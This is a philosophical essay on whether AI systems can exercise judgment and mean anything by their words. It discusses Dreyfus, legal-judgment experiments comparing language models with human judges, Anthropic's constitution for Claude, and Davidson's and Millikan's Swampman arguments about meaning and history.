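The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that computers would fail where no rule settles what to do. His 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* discussed programs that applied explicit rules to explicit facts. He argued that people do not recognize things by checking off a list of neutral features. The same haze on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. In his view, our grasp of the whole guides how we see the parts, and that grasp comes from past experience and from having a body that moves around and handles things.

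Dreyfus's main example was speech. The machines of the time could tell apart between twenty and a hundred sound patterns, but failed beyond that. He wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a machine that would take dictation. Dictation software is now common, and it has no body. But engineers built it largely by giving up the method Dreyfus attacked. They trained networks on huge numbers of recordings, and the networks use the surrounding words to identify unclear sounds. He was right that lists of rules and features would not be enough, but wrong to think that only a being with a body could manage without them.

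With his brother Stuart, an engineer and mathematician, Dreyfus later described how people acquire a skill. They used driving as one of their examples:

- A novice follows rules that need no feel for the situation, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
- An advanced beginner also goes by things that are hard to define, such as the sound of the engine.
- A competent driver faces too many such details to attend to them all, so she chooses a goal, such as getting there quickly, and takes the result to heart.
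- A proficient driver feels that she is taking a wet bend too fast, and then works out whether to brake.
- An expert eases off the pedal without working anything out.

The brothers thought that learners who stayed detached from their successes and failures would not get far beyond competence.

This is a plausible account of how people learn to drive, nurse or play chess, and it supports the idea that practice is the usual cause of skill. It fits the law less well, because an experienced judge with a hard case reads the briefs and drafts an opinion rather than simply seeing the answer. Sometimes she finds while drafting that she can't justify the conclusion she had reached. And years of practice don't guarantee improvement by themselves. A doctor who never finds out what happened to the patients she sent home could practise for decades without getting better at that decision.

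### An expert without the years

The third premise matters most for machines, and an imaginary case can help test it. Ana has just qualified as a nurse and has never assessed a patient. Overnight, a device alters her brain to give her the skill of the country's best emergency nurse, but no false memories of earning it. The next evening, a man comes in with mild stomach pain. Something about his colour and stillness bothers her, so she sends him ahead of the other patients, and the surgeons find that his aorta is about to burst. She continues to assess patients this well for months, including some with conditions that the other nurse never met.

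It would be odd to say that Ana only seems to judge, since she attends to the patient, can be wrong about him, and changes her mind when the blood tests come back. If practice were part of what judgment is, as being issued by the central bank is part of being a banknote, then her decision would be a forgery and the older nurse's identical decision in the next room would be genuine, but it is hard to see what calling it "genuine" would add.

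One reply is that Ana does have a history of practice, namely the older nurse's. Whether a copied history belongs to the copy is a hard question, but we can avoid it by supposing that the device malfunctioned and produced the skill by a fluke. She would still have spotted the man with the aorta. (The philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, a creature assembled by lightning, raises a separate problem about whether its thoughts are about anything. Ana has lived among people and their illnesses all her life, so her thoughts are in no such danger.)

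A better reply is that Ana is not entitled to trust her judgment on the first evening. The older nurse knows that her own hunches have usually been right, whereas Ana has only a strange feeling about a man with a stomach ache. Ana's colleagues ought to double-check her decisions for a while. But this requires only evidence that her judgment is reliable, which she could have after a few hundred patients. How those patients fared would then justify her colleagues' trust, and nobody would need to know how she acquired the skill.

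Her skill could also become outdated, as new drugs and new diseases change how sick people look. To keep it, she would need to go on learning, so this requirement concerns her future more than her past. It is a serious one for a language model, whose weights ordinarily stay fixed after training.

So the third premise looks false as a claim about what judgment is, at least where judgment is a skill. It could still be true as a claim about how judgment is acquired. Perhaps everything in the real world that has this skill acquired it through its own practice, and Ana's device is unrealistic.

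### Practice, or a record of practice?

Some machines have plainly learned from practice of their own, though nobody would say they had lived a life. In 2017 the company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and had it play millions of games against itself. The program changed in response to its wins and losses until it beat the strongest existing chess program.

Pretraining on text is harder to classify. A model trained on court reports learns from other people's decisions, as a law student does when she reads them, and she is not yet practising as a judge. But if she covers the last page of each report, writes down the outcome she expects and then checks it, she is doing an exercise. Pretraining resembles that exercise, because the network assigns probabilities to the next word before the training algorithm corrects it.

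However, the student is practising how to predict courts' decisions. If a court got a case wrong, she learns to make the same mistake, and she can seldom find out from the report how the parties fared afterwards. The reports may also leave out part of how judges decide. In the experiment described in *Judge AI*, sympathy for the defendant influenced human judges, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. A model trained on judges' opinions learns how they justify their decisions, which may differ from how they reach them.

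Post-training is closer to practice, because the model produces answers and is changed by their ratings. When a program checks whether code runs, the feedback is about as reliable as the result of a chess game. No program can check whether the outcome of a custody dispute is right, so the reward there depends on a rater's opinion of the answer. The model gets practice at producing answers that raters approve of, and how close this is to practice at judging depends on the raters.

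One result suggests how much these later choices matter. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, from Vanderbilt Law School, reports on 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems about whether to break a contract when a better offer arrives and damages would fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both models probably learned from much of the same text, so the human decisions recorded in it are unlikely to explain most of this gap.

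### Models and judges on the same cases

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have run two experiments with language models in the position of human judges. The one in *Judge AI* used an appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the issue was whether his help had to be specifically directed at the crimes. Across versions of the case, the precedent favoured either upholding or reversing his conviction, and he was either remorseful and had worked for reconciliation or unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

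GPT-4o and the judges differed most clearly when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favoured conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while about 40% of the judges did. Overall, precedent influenced GPT-4o and the students, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o more like the judges by telling it to consider sympathy, or to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks that judges do and should look beyond the formal law. As a realist, it gave policy reasons for the same outcome. Of fourteen further runs with other models and settings, twelve gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'.

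These results call for caution. Each combination had only about eight judges, and they upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when precedent favored reversal, which is hard to explain on any theory. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out some of the cues about sympathy. It also did not follow precedent very strictly, since a precedent for reversal lowered its rate of upholding convictions by only about 22 percentage points. Posner and Saran suggest that it had learned that appeal courts usually uphold the lower court's decision.

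The second experiment used the more ordinary case of the two friends in the car. The passenger's injuries were worth $750,000, but Kansas law capped the award at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap. Some of the 61 federal judges had to apply South Dakota's open standard, and others Wyoming's simple rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. In 52% of their decisions, the judges chose the state that the experiment's designers counted as correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each did so in all 200 runs. Older models ranged from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50% for GPT-4.1.

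GPT-4.1 was right every time under the South Dakota standard and wrong every time under the Wyoming rule, so its errors were systematic even though its overall score looks like guesswork. Posner and Saran suggest that it favoured the law of the friends' home state regardless of which law governed. If so, it had learned a pattern that suits many cases and applied it to cases that it does not suit. Learners who know only examples always run some risk of this mistake, and an average score can hide it.

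The judges' 52% is also weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, while the designers thought it applied in 46%, and they avoided it more under the open standard than under the rule. They may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two thirds of her award. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, so some of the supposed errors may have been reasonable uses of discretion. One judge, for instance, gave weight to the passenger's long treatment in Kansas and considered the shared home state trivial by comparison.

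A third study tests more directly the ability to weigh a rule against the circumstances. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the law. The humans balanced the two. This is better evidence for the sceptic than a high rate of rule-following, because someone with practical wisdom has to notice when a rule is about to do harm without forgetting why the rule exists. However, all three models came out in 2024 or 2025, and the change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in the car case shows how quickly such findings can become outdated.

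### Agreement with ordinary people

Juries often have to decide what a reasonable person would have done. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether language models judge this as ordinary people do by repeating three published studies with models in place of the human subjects. He used up to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. In the main condition, each model played a person with a given age, income and politics. Every answer came from a fresh session, so the model could not adjust it to fit earlier ones.

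The negligence study involved cases in which someone had failed to take a precaution. Legal textbooks emphasize whether the precaution was worth its cost. Ordinary people had cared much more about whether most others took it, and so did six of the seven models in this part.

In the consent study, a customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item away. The shop assistant lies to him either about what the item is or about whether it earns points. People had said that the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet that he consented more fully when told that lie. On each of these judgments, seven of the eight models agreed with people.

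| | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra negligence if most others take the precaution (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Extra negligence if the precaution is cheap (21-point scale) | 1.1 | 4.41 |
| Consent after a lie about the item (1 to 7) | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after a lie about the points (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| How much the lie about the item mattered (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.00 |
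| How much the lie about the points mattered (1 to 7) | 6.31 | 6.41 |

The third study was about a fee hidden in a contract's small print after a salesman had promised there was none. Like the human subjects, all eight models rated the fee higher on whether it would stand up in court than on whether the customer had agreed to it, and lowest on whether it was fair. Five of the eight were closer to laypeople than to legal professionals, though with so few models that could be chance.

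Arbel concludes that models are better at telling what tends to matter to people than how much it matters. The table supports this. For example, the effect of common practice on negligence is nearly twice as large in the models as in people. This difference may not matter to a regulator choosing between two warning labels, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding a case, because the difficulty is often in weighing considerations that everybody can list. Aristotle's account of virtue is also largely about amounts, since he thought acting well means avoiding both too much and too little.

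Agreement with people shows that a system can pick up subtle patterns in human judgment without having been cheated by a shop assistant or sat on a jury. Some of these patterns contradict textbook legal doctrine, so the models can't simply have been repeating it, although the original studies may have been in their training data. This counts against the idea that such knowledge can come only from personal experience. But Arbel asked the models to play ordinary people, and predicting a verdict is different from reaching one. A good pollster might know what most jurors will say about a case without having an opinion of her own.

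### Who decided better?

Disagreement with people is harder to interpret, since whoever disagrees may be judging better, worse or just differently. Later events can sometimes show which. *Judge AI* cites a 2018 study of bail in New York, where judges were legally supposed to consider only whether a defendant would flee. A statistical model predicted this so much better than the judges that using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Experienced judges had seen many defendants, but the model drew on the outcomes of far more cases.

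No later event shows whether the general's conviction should have stood. Posner and Saran doubt that anyone can know who decided better, because people disagree about what good judging is. Formalists want judges to follow the law as it is written, so they would prefer GPT-4o. Legal realists think that judges should sometimes depart from the written law to avoid a bad result, and that this helps the public to accept the law. Researchers usually grade models by how well they match human decisions, but doing so here would assume that the human decisions were better.

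Posner and Saran do offer one clue. GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and hardly anyone thinks that students make better judges than professionals, so GPT-4o was probably the worse judge. This is a modern form of Aristotle's argument about the young. But it assumes that experience accounts for the difference between judges and students, and that the difference is an improvement. Experience can also teach bad habits. A judge who has learned to go easier on likeable defendants may have become wiser about people, or just less careful about the law. The professionals could be worse in this respect even if they are better judges overall.

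### What developers say they are training

At least one developer now says it is trying to train judgment. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long document, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, on the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. *Claude's Constitution* describes two ways to guide a model. The first is to give it clear rules, which are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get around. The second is to cultivate good values and judgment, which can adapt to situations that the rules don't cover. The document generally favors the second approach but keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

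Anthropic gives two reasons for favoring judgment over rules in guiding Claude. The first is that Claude is highly capable, so Anthropic wants to trust it as we trust experienced senior professionals, who use their judgment instead of working through a checklist. The second is that training on a narrow rule can affect Claude's broader view of itself. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this would not help the person, it might learn that it is the kind of thing that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles to exercise good judgment in new situations.

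The legal and security publication Lawfare called the document "Aristotelian to its core", but Aristotle would have questioned the method. He thought that people become just by doing just things, and he compared those who only discuss virtue to patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then ignore the advice. Kant's regress raises a related worry, because the reason behind a rule is itself general, and a model that knows the reason still has to work out what it implies for the person in front of it. These objections would be strong if Anthropic only showed Claude the document. Askell and Carlsmith write that it plays a crucial role in training, so whether it can produce judgment depends on what kind of practice that training involves.

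The comparison with senior professionals is weaker than the point about generalization. A hospital lets a senior surgeon depart from the checklist partly because colleagues have watched her results for years. A newly released model may be just as capable, but like Ana on her first evening, it has no track record. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge something close to this elsewhere in the document. They ask Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, because imperfect training could have given it mistaken views or bad values without its knowing.

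The document states an aim, which Anthropic admits Claude may not always meet. The Claude model that Katz and Zamir found so rigid came out before the document. Repeating their six experiments with models trained on the document would be a fair test of whether Anthropic's approach helps a model balance a rule against the case at hand.

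## A history of contact with things: Davidson's argument and Swampman

Ana, who gained her nursing skill overnight, had never assessed a patient, but she had known sick people all her life. Donald Davidson thought that a being with no past dealings with anything could not even judge badly that a man was ill, because its thoughts would not be about men or illness. If Davidson was right, history matters even for judgment in the least demanding sense, which is taking something to be true.

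### What a typed conversation leaves out

Davidson (1990), in *Turing's Test*, asked what an interrogator could learn about a machine by exchanging text with it. He dropped Turing's comparison with a human player, since something might think even if anyone could tell it from a person. In his version the interrogator questions a single object and decides whether it is thinking. His argument runs roughly as follows:

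1. A computer's answers express its own thinking only if it means something by them.
2. It means something by them only if it has a history of dealings with things and with other speakers, which connects its words to the world.
3. A typed conversation does not reveal whether it has that history.
4. So passing the test does not show that it thinks.

The first two steps are constitutive, since they are about what meaning and thinking are. The third step and the conclusion are evidential, because they concern what the interrogator can find out. A computer with a rich past might pass the test and be thinking, but the interrogator would not know it.

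Davidson thought that a computer's good answers could not be accidental. They must depend on someone's knowledge of English and of the world, but that knowledge may be the programmer's. If the programmer gave the computer only rules for connecting words with other words, its answers would be about things only in what Haugeland called a derivative way.

This problem hardly comes up with people. We see that a speaker is a person and infer, usually correctly, that she learned her words in the ordinary way, by hearing them in the presence of the things they name. We cannot assume this about a computer, so Davidson wanted the interrogator to see the computer and watch it respond to things they could both observe.

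A robot that says "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes into view might still not mean *dog* by "dog". Davidson compared such a robot with a man who has never seen or heard of dogs but grew up among "cogs", different animals that look exactly like them. He calls cogs "dogs". When he meets a real dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. He would say the same things as we do in front of the same animals, so the difference in meaning must come from his past. Davidson concluded that a computer with no experience of dogs cannot mean *dog* by "dog", and that there is no reason to think it means anything at all.

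The man with the cogs means something different from us because he has a different history. This supports the idea that history helps to determine *which* thing a word is about, but not the second conclusion, that someone with no history would mean nothing.

Davidson accepted that a machine could think in principle. In "Representation and Interpretation", another essay from 1990, he wrote that it would make no difference in principle if we were made of silicon or reconstituted orange juice. But he required that a thinking artefact had learned from its interactions with the world. It would also need to resemble a person enough for a human being to interpret it, because he held that what we could not interpret is not thought. This last claim is much more contentious than anything in the numbered argument.

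In the same essay he argued that nothing can have just one belief. A computer might report that a flight leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but it does not know this if it has no idea what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. This was a good objection to the timetable programs of 1990, but it is weaker against language models, which can explain all of these things. Giving better answers does not, however, provide a system with the history Davidson also requires. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, applies Davidson's criticism to recent language models and concludes that they have not overcome it.

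### Two people and a duck

Davidson's account of how words get their meaning explains why he thought other people were necessary. It is easiest to follow with an example.

A small girl stands by a pond with her grandmother and says "duck" whenever a duck swims past. Each time, before she speaks, light bounces off the feathers, an image forms on her retina and signals travel along her optic nerve. It seems obvious that she is talking about the duck and not the signals. But if we consider the girl alone, we have more reason to say she is talking about the signals, because they would make her say "duck" even if no duck were there.

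Her grandmother notices ducks too. She also notices that the girl makes the same sound each time, and she smiles when the girl makes it and a duck is there. Different light reaches their eyes, and they share no nerves, but if we trace the causes of their responses back, the two lines meet at the duck. Davidson called this triangulation. The girl's word is about the common cause of both responses, and each can notice how the other responds to it.

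Then a white plastic bag drifts by and the girl says "duck". Her grandmother tells her it's a bag. The girl would be right if the word were about the signals in her nerves, but it is about ducks, so she is wrong. The disagreement also gives her a chance to learn that something can seem to be a duck without being one.

Davidson thought that nobody could judge without understanding this difference. A sunflower that turns towards a lamp has in a way made a mistake, but it cannot think that it has. Mice are good at telling cats from trees, but in his view they have no concept of a cat, because they can't understand having mistaken something else for one. For similar reasons, he denied that dogs make judgments. Polanyi set a much lower standard, finding the beginnings of judgment in an animal's ability to learn.

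For Davidson, triangulation is a constitutive requirement. Without a second creature, he thought, there would be no fact about what the first is responding to. He stressed in "The Second Person" that he was not asking how we could verify it. The requirement is social only in a thin sense, because the two people do not need to follow the same rules or use the same words. One could speak Sherpa and the other English, as long as each could interpret the other.

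It is less clear that triangulation takes two people. A hermit who sees a duck, hears it quack and feels its feathers also has several causal lines that meet at the duck. He can wade in and discover that the white thing is a bag, just as the walker in Haugeland's example discovered that his deer was a cow. Davidson could reply that the hermit may only have changed his response, like a sunflower turning back to the sun, without thinking that his first response was wrong. But the same may be true of the girl when she stops calling bags ducks. If her grandmother's correction can lead her to the idea of a mistake, we need a reason why wading in and finding a bag could not do the same for the hermit. The lines also meet at more than one thing, since they cross at the duck's head and at the side of it that faces the bank.

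### Swampman

Davidson's best-known example, from *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), takes away a thinker's history and leaves everything else in place. Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognize Davidson's friends and seems to return their greetings in English. He moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference between him and Davidson.

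Davidson still thought there was a difference between himself and Swampman. Swampman cannot recognize Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and he cannot remember Davidson's house. He did not learn the sound "house" in a setting that could give it a meaning. Davidson could not see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he made, or have any thoughts.

The point about recognition is easy to accept, because nobody can recognize a person he has never encountered, or remember a war that ended before he was born, however vivid the impression. "Recognize" and "remember" describe a state partly by its cause. So does "sunburn," an example Davidson gives elsewhere in the essay. Two people's skin can be in exactly the same condition although only one has sunburn, because the sun did not cause the other's burn.

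But the second person is still burnt. Similarly, Swampman doesn't remember where the house is, but something in his head takes him to the right door. Davidson's argument requires judging to be like having sunburn, not just a burn, and the Swampman story does not establish this.

One reason to doubt Davidson's argument is that Swampman's lack of a past makes no difference to what he does. Suppose a neighbour assumes that he believes the last bus leaves at eleven and that he wants to catch it. She expects to see him at the stop a few minutes before, and he is there, just as Davidson would have been. The beliefs that would have explained Davidson's behaviour predict Swampman's equally well, so a history seems unnecessary.

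Davidson's defenders can answer that a judgment must not only produce behaviour but also be right or wrong. If the timetable has changed, the neighbour will say that Swampman was wrong about the bus. But she may only be applying the standard that Davidson's belief would have had to meet. To show that Swampman himself was wrong, she would need to find something about him, as he is now, that makes his state right or wrong depending on the timetable.

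### How long would he have to wait?

Davidson qualified his verdict in a footnote, allowing that an object created by accident or by design could think. Swampman, he wrote, "simply needs time". Once he had enough causal dealings with the things around him behind him, we could sensibly describe him as thinking about them.

Davidson did not say how much time Swampman would need. Swampman would meet the friends within hours, and by the end of the week he would have slept in the house, eaten in it and talked about it with other people. If a week is enough, then on Monday his sentence "The house is cold" means nothing, and by Friday it means that the house is cold, though he has used it the same way all week.

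Davidson could reply that thoughts arrive by degrees, as he said they do in a developing child. But a child's abilities grow with her experience, while Swampman's are complete from the start. A week of contact with things would leave a newborn baby with hardly any concepts. If the same week gives Swampman thousands, they must come mostly from the abilities he already had, and the week only connects those abilities to particular things. That makes the requirement of a history rather easy to meet. A machine built with the right abilities might need only a short time in the world, though it could never remember anything that happened before it existed.

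### A brain with no purpose

The philosopher Ruth Millikan imagined an accidental double of this kind in 1984, three years before Swampman, and also denied that it would have beliefs. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she points out that Swampman lacks both a personal past, which concerned Davidson, and an evolutionary past, which concerns her more.

Millikan holds a version of teleosemantics, the theory that what a thought represents depends on biological functions, which depend on selection history. Hearts have the function of pumping because of selection, and so do the organs that form our beliefs have a function, which they can perform well or badly. Swampman's brain has no such history. Millikan writes that if it would make good soup, making soup is as much its function as thinking. Nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and she concludes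 that he does not think at all.

Swampman's present dispositions might provide the standard instead. Jerry Fodor thought that what a thought is about depends mostly on what *would* cause it, which allows Swampman to have the same thoughts as Davidson. Millikan argues that dispositions can't provide the standard. Suppose Swampman sees a woman in the garden, takes her for Davidson's wife and never finds out that she is the wife's sister, Elise. We can call this a mistake only if we have a reason to say that his thought was about the wife and not about whichever sister he happened to see.

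The natural suggestion that only the wife would cause the thought under normal conditions requires an account of which conditions are normal. Swampman would fail to recognize the wife in a good enough disguise, and he would take a good enough mechanical rabbit for a rabbit. We want to exclude such conditions, and Millikan thinks we can identify them only by looking at history. She can tell beeches from elms at some distance, but not elms from ash trees so easily, because of how she learned. Swampman has learned nothing, so no conditions are normal for him.

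This is a better argument than the swamp story alone, because it explains why history is needed. A thinker's history determines which of their responses are mistakes. I think anyone who wants to do without history will find it difficult to explain what else could determine this. Swampman would take back his thought if he saw the two sisters side by side, but a clever enough trick would make him take back true thoughts as well, so we would have to decide which of his corrections count. Millikan may face a similar difficulty, because people with ordinary histories have been in all sorts of conditions, and it is not obvious that their pasts single out the normal ones precisely.

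On Millikan's view, spending years in Davidson's house would not obviously enable Swampman to think, because he would still have no ancestors. A machine has no ancestors either, so on this view it could think only if some other process, such as its training, could fill the role of natural selection.

Karen Neander, who also favours a theory based on selection, accepts the same verdict on Swampman. Millikan reports Neander's objection that philosophers should not interfere with the biologists' definition of a species, which excludes Swampman from ours. Millikan thinks more is needed to show that the dispute is not just about words. She recalls William James's story about campers who circled a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept turning to face them. They argued about whether they had gone around the squirrel, and the answer depended only on what they meant by "around".

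Her own answer is that psychology studies human beings, who form a group because they descend from other humans and resemble one another as a result. Students can learn about frogs by dissecting one for the same reason. Swampman resembles Davidson for a different reason, so facts about people in general do not extend to him as they do to the next baby. This shows that he falls outside human psychology, but intelligent Martians would too, and we would not conclude that they had no thoughts. The argument that Swampman has no thoughts must therefore rest on his lack of functions.

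### Can an impossible creature teach us anything?

Other philosophers think Swampman is irrelevant. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau treats theories like Millikan's as scientific reductions and says that Swampman is "not even the start of an objection" to them. Similarly, chemists who identify water with H<sub>2</sub>O do not worry about an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but contains no hydrogen.

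Daniel Dennett is just as impatient with such examples. He imagines a cow giving birth to something that matches a shark atom for atom. He thinks a biologist who was asked whether it was a shark would take the question for a laboured joke, and he doubts that our answers to such questions reveal the essence of anything.

Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, describes a dispute in which critics use Swampman as a counterexample and defenders reply that he is neither real nor realistic, whereas representation is a kind that science studies. The defenders are right that a scientific theory need not fit everyone's first reaction to a strange story. But the animals we know have both a selection history and working brains, so observing them does not easily show which one makes their states represent things. The Swampman case is meant to separate the two. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics,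 Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that dismissing him as fictitious fails anyway, because critics can make much the same objection using real organisms.

*Why Swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* objects to the story itself, arguing that it ignores two of its own conditions: Swampman appears suddenly, and he appears in a different place from Davidson. The place seems easy to change, since the lightning could put Swampman where Davidson stood. The suddenness is harder to change, because a creature that developed gradually would have a history.

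The forum discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman* considers a compromise that would let Swampman think while keeping some talk of selection. On this version of the theory, his thoughts have meaning because it makes sense to see them as fitted to the world, much as it makes sense to explain a grandmaster's moves by her desire to win. A critic there objects that this is no longer a theory about history, because Swampman never went through any process that fitted his thoughts to anything. The critic seems right, because if it is enough that his thoughts work *as if* they had such a past, the past is not part of what gives them meaning.

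Our reactions to Swampman may depend partly on his name. *Zombie Intuitions* reports an experiment on a related character, the philosophers' zombie, which is physically identical to a person but has no consciousness. People judged it differently depending on whether the description called it a "zombie" or a "duplicate", although the two descriptions were logically equivalent. The experiment did not test Swampman, but his name also suggests a film monster, and people might be more willing to say that a "replica" has thoughts.

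### Thinking without contact

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts much of what Davidson says about particular thoughts but denies that it shows anything about thinking as such. He imagines Robo-John, a chance creation of a sandstorm, who behaves exactly like an ordinary man called John. Kuczynski agrees with Davidson that when Robo-John says "Plato was wise", he is not referring to Plato, because nothing connects him to Plato in the right way. But he argues that someone who dreams about goblins is thinking, even though there are no goblins to be connected to. In his view, Davidson wrongly supposed that concepts *consist* in causal connections, when some concepts only *involve* them.

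He supports this with a point about logic. To think that Socrates was bald, one needs a connection to Socrates. The thought that someone was bald does not require a connection to him:

Bald(Socrates) → ∃x Bald(x)

The formula on the right means that at least one thing, x, was bald. Kuczynski argues that if we could replace every particular object or kind in a thought in this way, someone could have the resulting thought without contact with anything.

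Removing Socrates from the thought still leaves the concept of baldness, and Davidson would ask how the thinker acquired it. Kuczynski's answer is clearest for the concept of a leg. He thinks we understand what a leg is by knowing what legs do, so a brain that had always been in a vat, receiving the same signals as ours, could have the concept. If you discovered that you were such a brain, you might conclude that your idea of Plato had been empty, but not your idea of a leg.

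This postpones the problem, because we can't say what legs do without mentioning creatures, support and movement, and Davidson can raise the same question about those concepts. Joseph Levine suggested something similar about Swampman, who might be unable to think about water but still able to think about a watery substance. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* rejects the suggestion. Mathematics is a better case for Kuczynski, whichever side is right about legs and watery substances. It is hard to see what a thinker would need to have had contact with before it could judge that seven is prime. Kuczynski says it would be nonsense to call you a better mathematician than your brain's twin just because you had been in contact with the world.

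As a fallback, Kuczynski argues that if contact is necessary for every thought that could be true or false, then intelligence must be something other than handling such thoughts, since a duplicate of Einstein's brain in a vat would obviously not be stupid. The duplicate may then be intelligent, but it still could not judge, because a mind with no thoughts that could be true or false has nothing to take to be true.

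If Davidson is right, a system without the right history of contact with dogs cannot judge that there is a dog in the yard, because nothing in it is about dogs. It might still judge that seven is prime or, if it has spent a year lifting boxes, that a box is heavy. To show that it judges nothing, we must add that every thought depends in the end on direct contact with things and that this system has had none.

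Davidson accepted the first half of that premise. He allowed that people can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but he thought all thought and language must have a foundation in direct connections with things. Since he also thought beliefs get much of their content from one another, a mind without that foundation would, in his view, have no beliefs at all. Mathematics is the most promising counterexample. The second half of the premise has to be settled separately for each system. A robot that has lifted boxes for a year has clearly had contact with boxes, but a model trained only on text has had contact with them, if at all, through the people who wrote about them.

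## Whether training is a history of the right kind

Swampman had no history, but a language model was trained on text that people wrote. If meaning requires a history, perhaps this training is enough.

Philosophers who think training is a history of the right kind explain this in two ways. One is that a model's words get their reference from earlier speakers, as ours do when we talk about the dead. The other is that training gives a model's internal states the function of keeping track of things, much as natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood.

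### Borrowing a name

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student called Luke who has only ever read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this sentence to a friend. It is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but it is still about Peano. Luke has therefore referred to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel. If ants at a picnic happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same sentence, they would not have said anything about anyone.

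A chain of speakers connects Luke to Peano. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's simplified picture, someone names a person, and others pick up the name and pass it on until it reaches people who know almost nothing about its bearer. We can talk about Plato because his name reached us this way. Experts can also fix what a word means. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false when he points to an elm and calls it a beech, because he uses "beech" for whatever trees the experts call beeches.

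Sceptics object that a language model receives only strings of symbols, and that the shape of a symbol doesn't determine what it refers to. But Luke also received only a string. Its history led back to Peano, and on Kripke's view that history determines what the string refers to, whether or not Luke knows about it. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to prove that models' words refer. They think this depends on whether a model belongs to a community that uses the words, and they count the model's ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does.

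The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already applied this kind of theory to machines in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They describe an imaginary program, SmartCredit, that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her credit. The bank points to the program's training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusted it to bring its outputs closer to scores that human assessors had given to past applicants. The arithmetic doesn't make the number a credit assessment, since the same network could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) extends the idea to ChatGPT. We can talk about Plato even though he is dead, and the text that connects us to him also connects ChatGPT to him.

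Davidson could accept that Luke refers to Peano and still deny that ChatGPT does, because Luke learned some of his words in the presence of the things they name, while a model trained only on text learned none of its words that way.

### The octopus and the man in the chamber

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this difference with a story in 2020. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the islanders discuss, but it becomes good at predicting their replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself. Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus has learned the form of the language but none of its meaning, and that the same is true of language models.

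Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they retell the story with an octopus that is never found out. Its messages still seem empty to many readers, so the story has to work without the prediction that the octopus will fail.

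Bender and Koller also said that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects. Cappelen and Dever reply that this is far too strict a test of whether someone can use a word, and the example of the man with the elm supports them. They also reply that we should ignore the story, because a few theorists' reactions to an odd tale count for little against billions of conversations in which people have found that ChatGPT understands them. This second reply is less convincing. People also confided in ELIZA, which understood nothing, so what a system can do is better evidence of understanding than how many people it has impressed.

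Mandelkern and Linzen tell a similar story with a different effect. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the outside world is a screen that shows him text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to use it, and writes things like "Get me out of here!" as well as sentences about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect that most people would say Izzy has joined our community and is referring to Peano.

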